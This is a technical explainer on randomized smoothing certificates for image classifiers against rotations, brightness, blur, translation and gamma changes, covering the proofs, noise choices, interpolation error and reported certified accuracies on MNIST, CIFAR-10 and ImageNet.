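# Randomized smoothing against rotations, warps, semantic changes and Wasserstein perturbations of inputs

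## What does it mean to certify a classifier against a transformation?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures but fail badly on pictures that someone has altered on purpose, even when the change is too slight for people to notice or too ordinary for them to care about. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. Certifying a classifier on a given picture means proving that no alteration within a stated range changes the label.

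Randomized smoothing is one way to get such a proof. It runs the network on many randomly changed copies of the picture and returns the label that gets the most votes. A small alteration to the picture can shift the vote by only a limited amount, which can be calculated. Researchers first did this for small changes to individual pixel values. They have since extended it to rotation, scaling, blur, brightness and general warps, and to changes measured by how much pixel mass moves and how far (the Wasserstein distance).

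Most of the image experiments use three public test sets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of ten kinds of object, 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet, by far the hardest of the three, contains photographs in a thousand classes. Researchers usually crop these photographs to 224 by 224 pixels.

### An attacker who picks an angle

In this literature, a transformation is a fixed function φ(x, α) of an image x and a parameter α, a number or vector that sets how much the image changes. For a rotation, α is the angle, and for a brightness shift, it is the amount added to every pixel. In the threat model of *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), the attacker may choose any α from a stated set, such as the angles between −30° and 30°, but cannot change the image in any other way. A certificate must show that the classifier gives φ(x, α) the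 same label as x for every α in the set.

In an early paper, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured how much damage this attacker can do. They tried 775 combinations of a rotation up to 30° and a shift up to about 10% of the image, and the accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

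Testing rotation angles one at a time can find an angle that fools a classifier, but it cannot prove that none exists. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give the example of a sweep from 0° to 90° in a million steps. Even if the classifier is right at 30° and at 30.00009°, some angle in between may still fool it. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that fool a classifier on individual images, they found them scattered across separate ranges. Shifts by whole pixels are an exception because there are finitely many, so a computer can test them all.

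The older and better studied attack adds a small number to each pixel value, with a separate number for each value. These numbers form a vector δ. Most work limits its ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common alternative is to limit the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the largest single change. On a CIFAR-10 image, this attacker controls 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers but can change each pixel value only slightly. An attacker who rotates the image controls only the angle, but changing it alters nearly every pixel.

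### Gaussian smoothing

The proof that later work builds on concerns the pixel attacker. It comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Start with any classifier f, the base classifier, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often under this noise:

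g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Let p_A be the probability of the top class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The theorem is that g returns the same class at x + δ for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here R is the certified radius and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5, and f returns one class on 90% of the noisy copies and another on the remaining 10%, then R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

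The proof is easiest to see with two classes. Moving the picture from x to x + δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All we know about f is that it returns class A on at least a share p_A of the original cloud. The worst possible f assigns A to a region that holds exactly p_A of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, we can build this region by ranking all points by the ratio of the shifted density to the original density, then adding them from the lowest ratio up until the region holds p_A of the original cloud. For two Gaussians of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore assigns A to a half-space whose flat boundary is at right angles to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.

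After the slide the centre of the cloud is closer to that boundary by ‖δ‖₂, and class A keeps a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The right-hand side is the formula for R with p_B = 1 − p_A. In the worked example, class A keeps at least 61% of the votes after a change of size 0.5, whatever f is. At 0.64 the vote could be tied, and at 1.0 class A's share could fall to 24%.

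No larger radius can be certified without knowing more about f. For any δ longer than R, the half-space is a classifier with the right p_A and p_B, and smoothing it gives a different label at x + δ. The theorem also requires no assumptions about f's internal structure, so f can be a network of any size or design. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes the method as the state of the art in robustness certification because it scales to large networks.

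The theorem does not guarantee a high p_A. A network trained only on clean pictures tends to do poorly on noisy ones, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that the smoothed classifier then does poorly too. The standard remedy is to train the base classifier on noisy pictures. Even then, the choice of σ is a trade-off, since more noise increases the radius but also obscures detail. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of clean pictures correctly with σ = 0.25 and only 44% with σ = 1.

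### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that class comes up. A binomial confidence interval turns the count into a lower bound on p_A, and one minus that bound serves as the upper bound on p_B. The procedure returns the class and a radius if the lower bound exceeds one half, and abstains otherwise.

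They set the failure probability at 0.001, so the procedure has at most a one in a thousand chance of returning a radius that is too large. This chance comes only from the random sampling. If the bound on p_A holds, no δ inside the radius can change the smoothed classifier's prediction, however the attacker chose it. With 100,000 samples, using the lower bound shrinks the radius only slightly. If 90,000 of the copies in the worked example had come out as class A, the lower bound on p_A would be about 0.897 and the radius 0.63 instead of 0.64.

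Certifying a large radius takes many more votes. Even if all n votes agree, they support a bound of at most 0.001^(1/n). A hundred unanimous votes give a radius of about 1.5σ and a hundred thousand give about 3.8σ, so a thousand times as many votes makes the radius only two and a half times as large. For a given number of votes, each noise level therefore has a maximum radius, beyond which certified accuracy is zero no matter how good the network is.

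Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes far fewer votes, but the classifier abstains more often when it uses fewer. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The certificate rules out a different label but not an abstention. An attacker can exploit this, because a δ just short of the certified radius may bring the vote close to a tie and force the classifier to abstain.

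### Certified and empirical accuracy

The experiments use two measures of accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate for the stated range of changes. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that a classifier still labels correctly under the particular attacks tried. The accuracy against the best possible attacker is at least the certified accuracy, sampling error aside, and at most the empirical robust accuracy.

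The ceiling that an attack puts on robust accuracy can be far too high. Engstrom and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network in three ways, within the same limits on rotation and shift. An attack that followed the gradient of the network's error, the standard method for testing robustness to pixel noise, left 63% of the pictures correctly classified. Taking the worst of ten random transformations left 20%, and the full grid search left 3%.

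A certificate concerns the stability of a prediction, not its correctness. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 on every input. Every input gets a certificate, but the classifier is useless. This is why certified accuracy counts only inputs that are also classified correctly. Checking that requires the true labels, which are available for a test set but not in use. In use, a picture that an attacker has already pushed into the wrong class can carry a valid certificate for the wrong label.

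### Why a pixel certificate does not cover a rotation

In principle, Gaussian smoothing can already certify a classifier against rotation. A rotated picture differs from the original by some δ, and if ‖δ‖₂ is below the certified radius, the label does not change. In practice, ‖δ‖₂ is often too large to meet this condition.

A radius of 0.64 allows only small changes to an image. By the arithmetic in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021), changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2 steps on the usual 255-step scale gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.43, and changing them by 8 steps gives 1.74. A radius of 0.64 therefore allows a change of about 3 steps in every value. It does not allow even one colour pixel to go from black to white, which is a change of √3, or 1.73.

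Rotating the picture by 3.6° moves a point at the edge of a CIFAR-10 image, 16 pixels from the centre, by one pixel. On an ImageNet picture, the same angle moves the edge by seven pixels. Where dark borders light, a shift of one pixel can put dark where light was. If ten such pixels each change by half the brightness range in all three colour channels, the change has an ℓ2 norm of 2.7, more than four times the certified radius, and most photographs have many more than ten pixels of outline. Certifying a radius of 2.7 with p_A = 0.9 would require σ of about 2.1, which is noise with a standard deviation about twice the whole range from black to white. A higher p_A allows a smaller σ, but with σ = 1, Cohen and colleagues could certify only 12% of ImageNet pictures at radius 3.0.

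In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) compared every CIFAR-10 test image with a rotated, scaled and shifted copy, and every pair differed by more than the usual pixel-noise limits. The copies combined three transformations, so the distances are larger than for a slight rotation alone. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) tested rotation without scaling or shifts. It converted MNIST digits into sets of points, added a random perturbation of fixed size and then rotated the result. The plain smoothing certificate failed even at small angles.

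Robustness gained through training also does not carry over from one kind of perturbation to another. Rowe and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to about 8 steps in pixel value and another against rotations up to 30° with shifts up to 3 pixels. The first kept 51% accuracy under a strong pixel attack and 16% under rotation and shift. The second kept 82% under rotation and shift and 0% under the pixel attack. These empirical figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower them, but they still show that resisting pixel changes and resisting rotation and shift are nearly separate problems.

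### Working in the space of the parameter

The solution is to measure the change in the transformation's parameters instead of in pixels. A rotation has one parameter, a translation has two, and a general affine map, which combines rotation, scaling, shear and shift, has six (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021, *DeformRS*). An ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values. An attacker who can only rotate a picture can produce only those pictures in a large ℓ2 ball that lie along a single curve, so nearly all the pictures a pixel certificate covers are ones the attacker can't produce.

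Converting a transformation into a range for each pixel can greatly understate how much change a classifier provably tolerates. Mohapatra and colleagues tested this with a deterministic verifier and no smoothing. They measured how far the lightness of a CIFAR-10 picture could change, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a small network's label remained provably safe. When they converted the lightness change into a range for each pixel and verified that, the average limit was 0.00043. When they described the change to the verifier as a single number, the limit rose to 0.047, about a hundred times as much. Splitting that number's range into pieces and verifying each piece raised it to 0.244. A direct search found actual failures at 0.263 on average, so the provable limit could not have risen much further.

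Smoothing can also certify a classifier against a transformation if the noise is added to the transformation's parameters instead of the pixels. For rotation, the classifier votes on copies of the picture rotated by many random angles, and the aim is a certified radius in degrees. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, did this for parameterized transformations in general. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) warns that smoothing certifies the space in which the noise is added, so radii from two different spaces are claims about different things. A certificate of 10° covers only an attacker who rotates the picture and does nothing more. Even that guarantee takes some work to prove, because a computer must resample a rotated picture on the pixel grid, and the resulting interpolation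 error breaks the simplest version of the proof.

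## When can noise be added to the transformation's parameter?

The simplest version of the proof works for any transformation whose parameters add up. Brightness is the plainest case, since adding 0.1 to every pixel value and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3 once. In general, a transformation φ is additive if

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, α + β)

for every picture x and all parameters α and β. Fischer and colleagues, who call such transformations composable, proved that Gaussian smoothing carries over to them with no change in the formula. The smoothed classifier g now returns the class that f gives most often on φ(x, ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I). It gives φ(x, α) the same label as x for every α with ‖α‖₂ < R, where R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) as before. Both σ and R are now in the units of the parameter, such as pixels of shift or steps of brightness.

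To see why, suppose the attacker submits φ(x, α). The classifier transforms this picture again at random and votes on φ(φ(x, α), ε), which by additivity equals φ(x, α + ε). The vote on the attacked picture is therefore a vote on the original picture, with the noise centred on α instead of zero. As in the pixel proof, the attack shifts the centre of a Gaussian, but here the Gaussian is over parameters instead of pixels. The argument doesn't depend on how far the picture moves in pixel space.

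Suppose the brightness noise has σ = 0.4 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If f returns one class on 90% of the randomly brightened and darkened copies, then R = 0.4 × 1.28, or about 0.51. On an ImageNet picture, a brightness shift of 0.51 has an ℓ2 norm of about 200. Pixel noise with σ = 0.5 and the same share of votes gave an ℓ2 radius of 0.64.

Li and colleagues' certificate for brightness shifts assumes that pixel values can leave the range from 0 to 1. Screens and image files clip values to this range, which breaks additivity. For example, raising a pixel at 0.8 by 0.4 takes it to 1, and lowering it by 0.4 then takes it to 0.6 instead of 0.8.

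### A test for any noise and any resolvable transformation

Fischer and colleagues' theorem needs Gaussian noise and parameters that add. Li and colleagues need neither. They call a transformation resolvable if two applications in a row always equal one application with some other parameter:

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β)).

The resolving function γ_α takes the parameter of the second application and returns the parameter of the single application that replaces both. A transformation is additive if γ_α(β) = α + β. Brightness combined with contrast is resolvable but not additive. Li and colleagues also require γ_α to be smooth and reversible, so that the noise still has a density they can calculate after γ_α has acted on it.

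Let ε₀ be the classifier's noise, with density f₀. After the attacker applies α, the classifier in effect classifies the original picture with noise ε₁ = γ_α(ε₀), whose density is f₁. As in the pixel proof, the worst base classifier assigns the top class to the parameter values with the lowest ratio f₁/f₀. We add these values to a set, lowest ratio first, until the set contains ε₀ with probability p, including only as many tied values as needed to reach p. Let ξ(p) be the probability that this set contains ε₁.

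After the attack, the top class keeps at least ξ(p_A) of the votes, and no other class can have more than 1 − ξ(1 − p_B). The label is therefore safe if

ξ(p_A) + ξ(1 − p_B) > 1.

When p_B = 1 − p_A, the test reduces to ξ(p_A) > 1/2. For Gaussian noise and an additive transformation with a single parameter, ξ(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |α|/σ), and the test recovers the radius R. Other kinds of noise give other radii, which is useful when Gaussian noise does not suit the transformation.

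### Blur

Gaussian blur is such a transformation. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that follow a bell curve whose width in pixels is the kernel radius. Blurring with radius 3 and then radius 4 gives the same picture as blurring once with radius 5, because the squared radii add (9 + 16 = 25). Blur is therefore additive if α is the squared kernel radius. Li and colleagues prove this with Fourier transforms. Blurring twice multiplies the transforms of the two bell curves, which are exponentials in α, so the exponents add.

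A squared radius cannot be negative, so the noise must be zero or positive. Li and colleagues considered exponential noise, uniform noise on [0, a], and a folded Gaussian, which is a Gaussian with its negative values flipped to positive.

Exponential noise leads to a very short proof. If its mean is m, a share e^(−α/m) of the copies have a squared radius above α. Exponential noise also has no memory: above α, it has the same shape as it had above zero. So if the attacker blurs the picture by α, the vote on the result is simply a vote among those copies of the original whose blur exceeds α. The top class wins this vote if fewer than half of these copies go to other classes. In the worst case, all the votes against the top class, a share 1 − p_A of the total, come from these copies. The label is safe if 1 − p_A is less than half of e^(−α/m), that is, if

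α < m · ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))).

With a mean of 10 and p_A = 0.99, the certified radius is 10 × ln 50, or about 39, which corresponds to a kernel radius of just over six pixels.

When p_B = 1 − p_A, the other two formulas are a(p_A − ½) for uniform noise and σ(Φ⁻¹((1 + p_A)/2) − Φ⁻¹(¾)) for a folded Gaussian. To make the comparison fair, all three kinds of noise in the table have a standard deviation of 10. The entries are certified squared kernel radii.

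| Share of votes p_A | Exponential | Folded Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| 0.99 | 39.1 | 31.5 | 17.0 |
| 0.999 | 62.1 | 43.4 | 17.3 |

Exponential noise is the worst of the three when the vote is close and by far the best when it is nearly unanimous. The difference comes from how much weight the attack can add to a dissenting vote. Under exponential noise, the attack multiplies the weight of every vote above α by the same factor, e^(α/m). Under a folded Gaussian, this factor grows without limit as the copies get blurrier, so a few wrong votes on the blurriest copies can carry a lot of weight. Uniform noise has a maximum of a, and the attack pushes some copies past it, to levels of blur that the classifier never voted on. Uniform noise therefore cannot certify more than a/2, even if every vote agrees.

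This comparison assumes that the base classifier is equally confident under all three kinds of noise, which may not be true. Li and colleagues therefore also tested all three with real networks, matching the standard deviations and keeping all other settings the same. Exponential noise gave the largest average certified radius on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The blur certificate works in one direction only, because more blur cannot sharpen a picture. With brightness, a defender can compute R for whatever picture arrives. If the attacker shifted it by less than R, the original is also within R of the received picture, so both get the same label. If the received picture already has a blur of α, its votes don't cover copies of the original with less blur. The defender can conclude only that the top class has at least e^(−α/m) · p_A of the votes on the original. That is a majority only if α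 < m · ln(2p_A), and this limit is never more than 6.9 when the mean is 10. The radius of 39 holds only when the defender computes it on the clean picture.

### Translation

A shift has two parameters, the distances moved across and down. Li and colleagues draw Gaussian noise for both and round it to whole pixels, which avoids resampling. The proof still holds with rounding as long as the attacker also moves the picture by whole pixels.

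The edges are more of a problem, because translation with black padding is not additive. If we move a picture ten pixels to the right and then ten to the left, the parameters add up to zero, so an additive transformation would leave the picture unchanged. But the first move pushes ten columns off the right edge, and the second fills those columns with black.

Li and colleagues instead fill the gap with a mirror image of the adjacent pixels, and state without proof that this makes translation additive. But mirroring loses pixels too. For example, a row a b c d that moves one place to the right and then back becomes a b c b. Shifts of up to 100 pixels on a picture 224 pixels wide can lose nearly half the picture. The translation certificates depend on ignoring this loss.

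Testing every whole-pixel shift avoids the difficulty because it works with any padding. Li and colleagues also ran this test on their trained networks, using the same ranges of shifts as in their smoothing experiments, and certified 98.8% of images on MNIST, 65.0% on CIFAR-10 and 43.2% on ImageNet.

### Certified accuracy for blur, brightness and translation

Li and colleagues trained the base classifiers on randomly transformed pictures and certified 500 test pictures from each dataset, using 100,000 votes for each. At that sample size, sampling error alone can move a figure by about four percentage points. The last column shows how an ordinary network, trained only on clean pictures, did against the strongest attack they tried.

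| Transformation | Dataset | Range | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (squared radius) | MNIST | up to 36 | 90.6% | 96.8% | 12.2% |
| | CIFAR-10 | up to 16 | 63.6% | 76.2% | 3.4% |
| | ImageNet | up to 36 | 51.6% | 59.2% | 8.2% |
| Brightness | MNIST | ±0.5 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.6% |
| | CIFAR-10 | ±0.4 | 87.0% | 87.8% | 42.6% |
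| | ImageNet | ±0.4 | 70.0% | 72.2% | 18.4% |
| Translation (mirrored edges) | MNIST | up to 8 pixels | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| | CIFAR-10 | up to 20 pixels | 80.8% | 87.0% | 4.2% |
| | ImageNet | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 73.0% | 46.2% |

Guaranteeing robustness to brightness changes reduces accuracy very little. The ordinary ImageNet network classified 74.4% of clean pictures correctly, and the smoothed one has a guarantee on 70.0%. The drop is small because a guarantee against a shift of 0.4 with σ = 0.4 requires only 84% of the votes, and the base classifier has learned to cope with brighter and darker pictures.

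Li and colleagues write that they saw no apparent loss of clean accuracy for resolvable transformations. Their results for brightness and translation support this, but their results for blur do not. On ImageNet, the blur classifier classified 59.2% of clean images correctly, 15 percentage points below the ordinary network, and on CIFAR-10 the loss was 12 points. Blur destroys detail, and the classifier's prediction is a vote over blurred copies of the image even when nobody has attacked it.

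Certified accuracy also depends on the amount of noise. To certify a squared radius of 36 with exponential noise of mean 5, the top class needs 99.96% of the votes, and certified accuracy on ImageNet was zero. With a mean of 10, the top class needs 98.6%, and certified accuracy was 51.6%. A mean of 20 lowers the requirement to 92%, but certified accuracy fell to 48.4% because the copies were harder to recognise. For translation, noise with σ = 20 cannot certify a shift of 100 pixels, since even 100,000 unanimous votes give a radius of only about 3.8σ, or 76 pixels. Certified accuracy was 50.0% with σ = 30 and 55.4% with σ = 40.

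A better proof could add little to the certified accuracy for blur and brightness on ImageNet. Under the strongest attacks, the smoothed classifiers still got 52.6% of pictures right for blur and 70.4% for brightness, both within about a point of the certified accuracy. For translation, they got 69.2% right, while the certified accuracy was 50.0%.

### Parameters that multiply

Some transformations have parameters that combine by multiplication rather than addition. Gamma correction, a common way to lighten or darken pictures, raises every pixel value between 0 and 1 to a power t. Applying powers t and then s is the same as applying ts, so the resolving function is multiplication, and a power of 1 changes nothing. One way to certify gamma correction is to add Gaussian noise to ln t, which is an additive parameter because ln(ts) = ln t + ln s. The certified range then extends equally far in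 both directions on the logarithmic scale, for example from t = 1/2 to t = 2.

Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, drew the power itself at random instead. Exponential noise would not do, because its density is highest at zero and the powers should cluster around 1. They chose the Rayleigh distribution, which takes only positive values and has a single hump, and scaled it so that its median is 1. With p_B = 1 − p_A, the smoothed label is then safe for every power between

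√(log₂(1/p_A)) and √(log₂(1/(1 − p_A))).

These limits are percentiles of the noise. With p_A = 0.9, the certified range runs from the 10th percentile, 0.39, to the 90th, 1.82. Gaussian noise on the logarithm with the same spread would certify 0.44 to 2.27, so the Rayleigh distribution certifies more lightening but less darkening.

Muravev and Petiushko compared Rayleigh noise on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise on the logarithm of the power. Rayleigh noise gave the best certified accuracy for small powers, and none of the others beat it at every power. When they flipped the distribution to favour large powers, it had the advantage there instead, but by a smaller margin. Large powers turn most pictures nearly black, which makes them hard to tell apart. A power of 10 reduces a mid-grey value of 0.5 to 0.001, while a power of 0.1 raises it only to 0.93.

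Using 1,000 votes per picture, they certified 81% of CIFAR-10 pictures for powers from 0.154 to 2.44 and 63% of ImageNet pictures for powers from 0.1 to 2.68. The ImageNet range is the widest that 1,000 votes can support, so all 1,000 copies of each of those ImageNet pictures must have received the right label. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on gamma-corrected pictures was about as robust to the transformation without the vote as with it, so smoothing made the robustness provable but added hardly any.

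All these figures apply only when pixel values keep their full precision. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, and if values are rounded to those levels after each correction, two corrections in a row are no longer equivalent to a single one. Muravev and Petiushko found that the rounding error was usually too large to ignore. They accounted for it with a second layer of smoothing over pixel noise, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 18% and 33% for powers from 0.86 to 1.15, a far narrower range than before. Rounding only partly explains the drop. Each vote over the power now required 50 further votes over pixel noise, so they could run only 20 to 40 votes over the power, and the base classifier also had to handle the pixel noise.

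They then tried scaling a picture up or down and returning it to its original size, after which it only looks less sharp. In theory, the factors of successive scalings multiply, just as powers do. In practice, each step resamples the picture on the pixel grid, and shrinking it discards detail that enlarging cannot restore. On CIFAR-10, the average resampling error was too large for the second layer of smoothing to handle with acceptable accuracy, and the problem persisted on high-resolution pictures such as ImageNet's.

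## Why do rotations break the basic proof, and can a second layer of noise repair it?

Turning a digital picture by 15° twice gives a different result from turning it by 30° once, because the computer rebuilds the picture on a square grid of pixels after each turn, which blurs it a little. The proof for additive transformations requires the two results to match, so it doesn't cover rotation. For the same reason, it doesn't cover scaling or shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

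### Bilinear interpolation

To rotate a picture, a computer goes through the pixels of the new picture one at a time. It turns each pixel's position backwards and looks up the colour at that point in the old picture. The point rarely falls exactly on a pixel, so the computer has to estimate the colour from the pixels nearby. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. If the point lies a fraction u of the way from left to right between them and a fraction v of the way from bottom to top, its value is

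(1 − u)(1 − v)·p₀₀ + u(1 − v)·p₁₀ + (1 − u)v·p₀₁ + uv·p₁₁,

where p₀₀ is the pixel at the bottom left, p₁₀ the one at the bottom right, p₀₁ the one at the top left and p₁₁ the one at the top right.

If we rotate a picture by 30°, the pixel ten places to the right of the centre takes its value from the point (8.66, 5) in the original. That point lies between the pixels (8, 5) and (9, 5), so the new value is 34% of the first and 66% of the second. If we instead rotate by 15° twice, the second rotation takes the value from the point (9.66, 2.59) in the intermediate picture, which is a mix of four pixels, each already a mix of four original pixels. The final value now depends on ten original pixels, and (8, 5) and (9, 5) together have only half the weight.

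The blur builds up with repeated rotation. *Discretizations of Isometries* (Guihéneuf, 2015) shows a picture of 220 by 282 pixels that has lost much of its detail after ten random rotations in the image editor Gimp. *Linear Interpolation Revitalized* (Blu, Thévenaz and Unser) uses repeated rotation to test the quality of interpolation methods. Rotating a square picture by 90° adds no blur, because every pixel lands exactly on a pixel position.

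### The step that fails

Write T_γ(x) for the picture x after a rotation by γ with interpolation. The attacker submits T_γ(x), and the smoothed classifier rotates it again by random angles β and counts the labels of T_β(T_γ(x)). The proof for additive transformations replaces this doubly rotated picture with T_{β+γ}(x), the original rotated once by the total angle. With interpolation, the two pictures are not the same. Fischer and colleagues call the difference between them the interpolation error:

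ε(β, γ, x) = T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_{β+γ}(x).

Li and colleagues use the same name for a different pixel difference, which arises in their own method.

The vote on the attacked picture is therefore a vote on T_{β+γ}(x) + ε instead of T_{β+γ}(x). A network may label these two pictures differently even when ε is small, as adversarial examples show. The top class's share of the votes on the original picture, p_A, then does not limit how many votes that class can lose after the attack.

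The error is not always small, either. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Shifting it by half a pixel interpolates the white pixel into two grey ones, each 0.5. A second half-pixel shift gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas a single whole-pixel shift of the original row gives 0, 1, 0. For this one white pixel in one colour channel, the difference has an ℓ2 norm of 0.61, about the size of the certified radius in the worked example of pixel smoothing.

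### Ignoring the error

The simplest of Fischer and colleagues' three defences, BaseSPT, smooths over the angle and ignores the interpolation error. It has no guarantee, but it works with ordinary networks without retraining. They tested it with 1,000 random rotations or shifts per vote, against an attacker who tries 100 random transformations and keeps the one with the highest loss.

| Dataset | Attack range | Network, clean | Network, attacked | BaseSPT, attacked |
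|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 99% | 73% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 91% | 26% | 85% |
| ImageNet | ±30° | 76% | 56% | 76% |
| MNIST | ±4 pixels | 99% | 3% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±4 pixels | 91% | 44% | 79% |
| ImageNet | ±20 pixels | 76% | 65% | 75% |

These figures probably overstate BaseSPT's robustness. The attacker chose the transformations that most harmed the ordinary network, and the smoothed classifier was then tested on the same transformed images. An attacker who targeted the smoothed classifier might succeed more often.

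In the *Supplementary Material for Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer and colleagues computed certified radii for BaseSPT as if rotations were additive. They did this for 30 pictures from each dataset, then rotated each picture by random angles within its radius and checked the label. The label changed for 14 of the 30 CIFAR-10 pictures, one ImageNet picture and no MNIST pictures.

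They then removed possible causes one at a time. When they blacked out everything outside a central circle and retrained the network, the number of failures on CIFAR-10 fell from 14 to 10. When they also replaced each double rotation with a single rotation by the total angle, the number fell to zero. A defender could not do this, because it requires the attacker's angle and the original picture, but the result confirms that the failures came from the resampling rather than another gap in the argument.

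### A second layer of noise

The interpolation error changes the pixels, and Gaussian smoothing already certifies against small pixel changes, so Fischer and colleagues smooth twice. The inner classifier h adds pixel noise to a picture and returns the base classifier's most frequent label. The outer classifier g rotates its input by many random angles, passes each rotated copy to h, and returns the label that h gives most often.

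Suppose ‖ε‖₂ is at most E. To certify a picture x, we rotate it by random angles β and count a copy T_β(x) towards class A only if h labels it A with a certified pixel radius of at least E. Copies with a smaller radius count as wrong, even if h labels them correctly. Let p_A be the share of copies that count towards A.

When the attacker submits T_γ(x), the outer classifier votes on T_β(T_γ(x)), which lies within E of T_{β+γ}(x). If T_{β+γ}(x) is one of the copies that count towards A, then h also labels T_β(T_γ(x)) as A. So A gets at least as many votes as it would on x with the random angles centred on γ instead of zero. This is the shifted Gaussian of the basic proof, so the formula for R applies again, with R now in degrees.

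In practice, E may not hold for every random angle, and the inner certificates come from sampling, so a few of them may be wrong. Fischer and colleagues show how to allow for both. If the inner classifier can fail to behave as required with probability at most ρ, the radius becomes

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A − ρ) − Φ⁻¹(p_B + ρ)).

In other words, assume that every failure took a vote from the top class and gave it to the runner-up.

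On CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues used E = 0.55 and pixel noise with σ = 0.3. The inner radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the inner vote's share for its top class. For the radius to reach 0.55, Φ⁻¹(p) must be at least 1.83, so p must be at least about 0.967. They estimated p from 15,000 noisy copies, and at their very strict confidence level, about 97.2% of those copies must agree. This certifies one rotated copy. The outer vote covers 50 angles, so one small image takes 50 × 15,000 = 750,000 network calls, plus 10,000 to guess the top class. The whole process took 90 seconds.

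Fifty angles are also few for the outer vote. The random angles had a standard deviation of 30°, so a radius of 30° requires p_A − ρ to be at least 0.84. With 50 angles, the confidence bound reaches that value only if at most one angle fails to return the top class. With 200 angles, about 18 can fail, but each picture then takes three million network calls and nearly six minutes.

### The circular vignette and the blur

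The double vote is practical only if E is small, because a larger E requires more pixel noise or an even more lopsided inner vote. Fischer and colleagues reduced E by applying two steps to every picture before passing it to the network.

The first step removes the corners. When a square picture rotates inside its frame, its corners leave the frame and black wedges come in. If the attacker rotates the picture by 30° and the classifier happens to rotate it by −30°, the total angle is zero. A single rotation by zero returns the original intact, but the two successive rotations lose the corners. Fischer and colleagues apply a vignette, which blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame. A rotation about the centre never brings anything into this circle from outside. The vignette discards 21% of the picture's area. For shifts, they use a rectangular vignette.

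They also apply a Gaussian blur. The interpolation error is mostly fine detail, because averaging neighbouring pixels changes a sharp edge far more than a gentle slope. In the row with one white pixel, first blurring that pixel to 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 cuts the error from 0.61 to 0.15. Neither step weakens the proof, provided the classifier applies both to every input.

Fischer and colleagues measured the largest interpolation error they could find by sampling, with and without each step:

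| Steps applied | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.51 | 18.17 | 75.69 |
| Vignette only | 2.47 | 2.66 | 9.25 |
| Blur only | 0.36 | 6.08 | 70.66 |
| Vignette and blur | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

The vignette makes no difference on MNIST once the picture is blurred, because the corners are already black. On ImageNet, the vignette matters far more than the blur. No usable amount of pixel noise could compensate for an error of 70, so rotation certificates for photographs apply only to the central disc.

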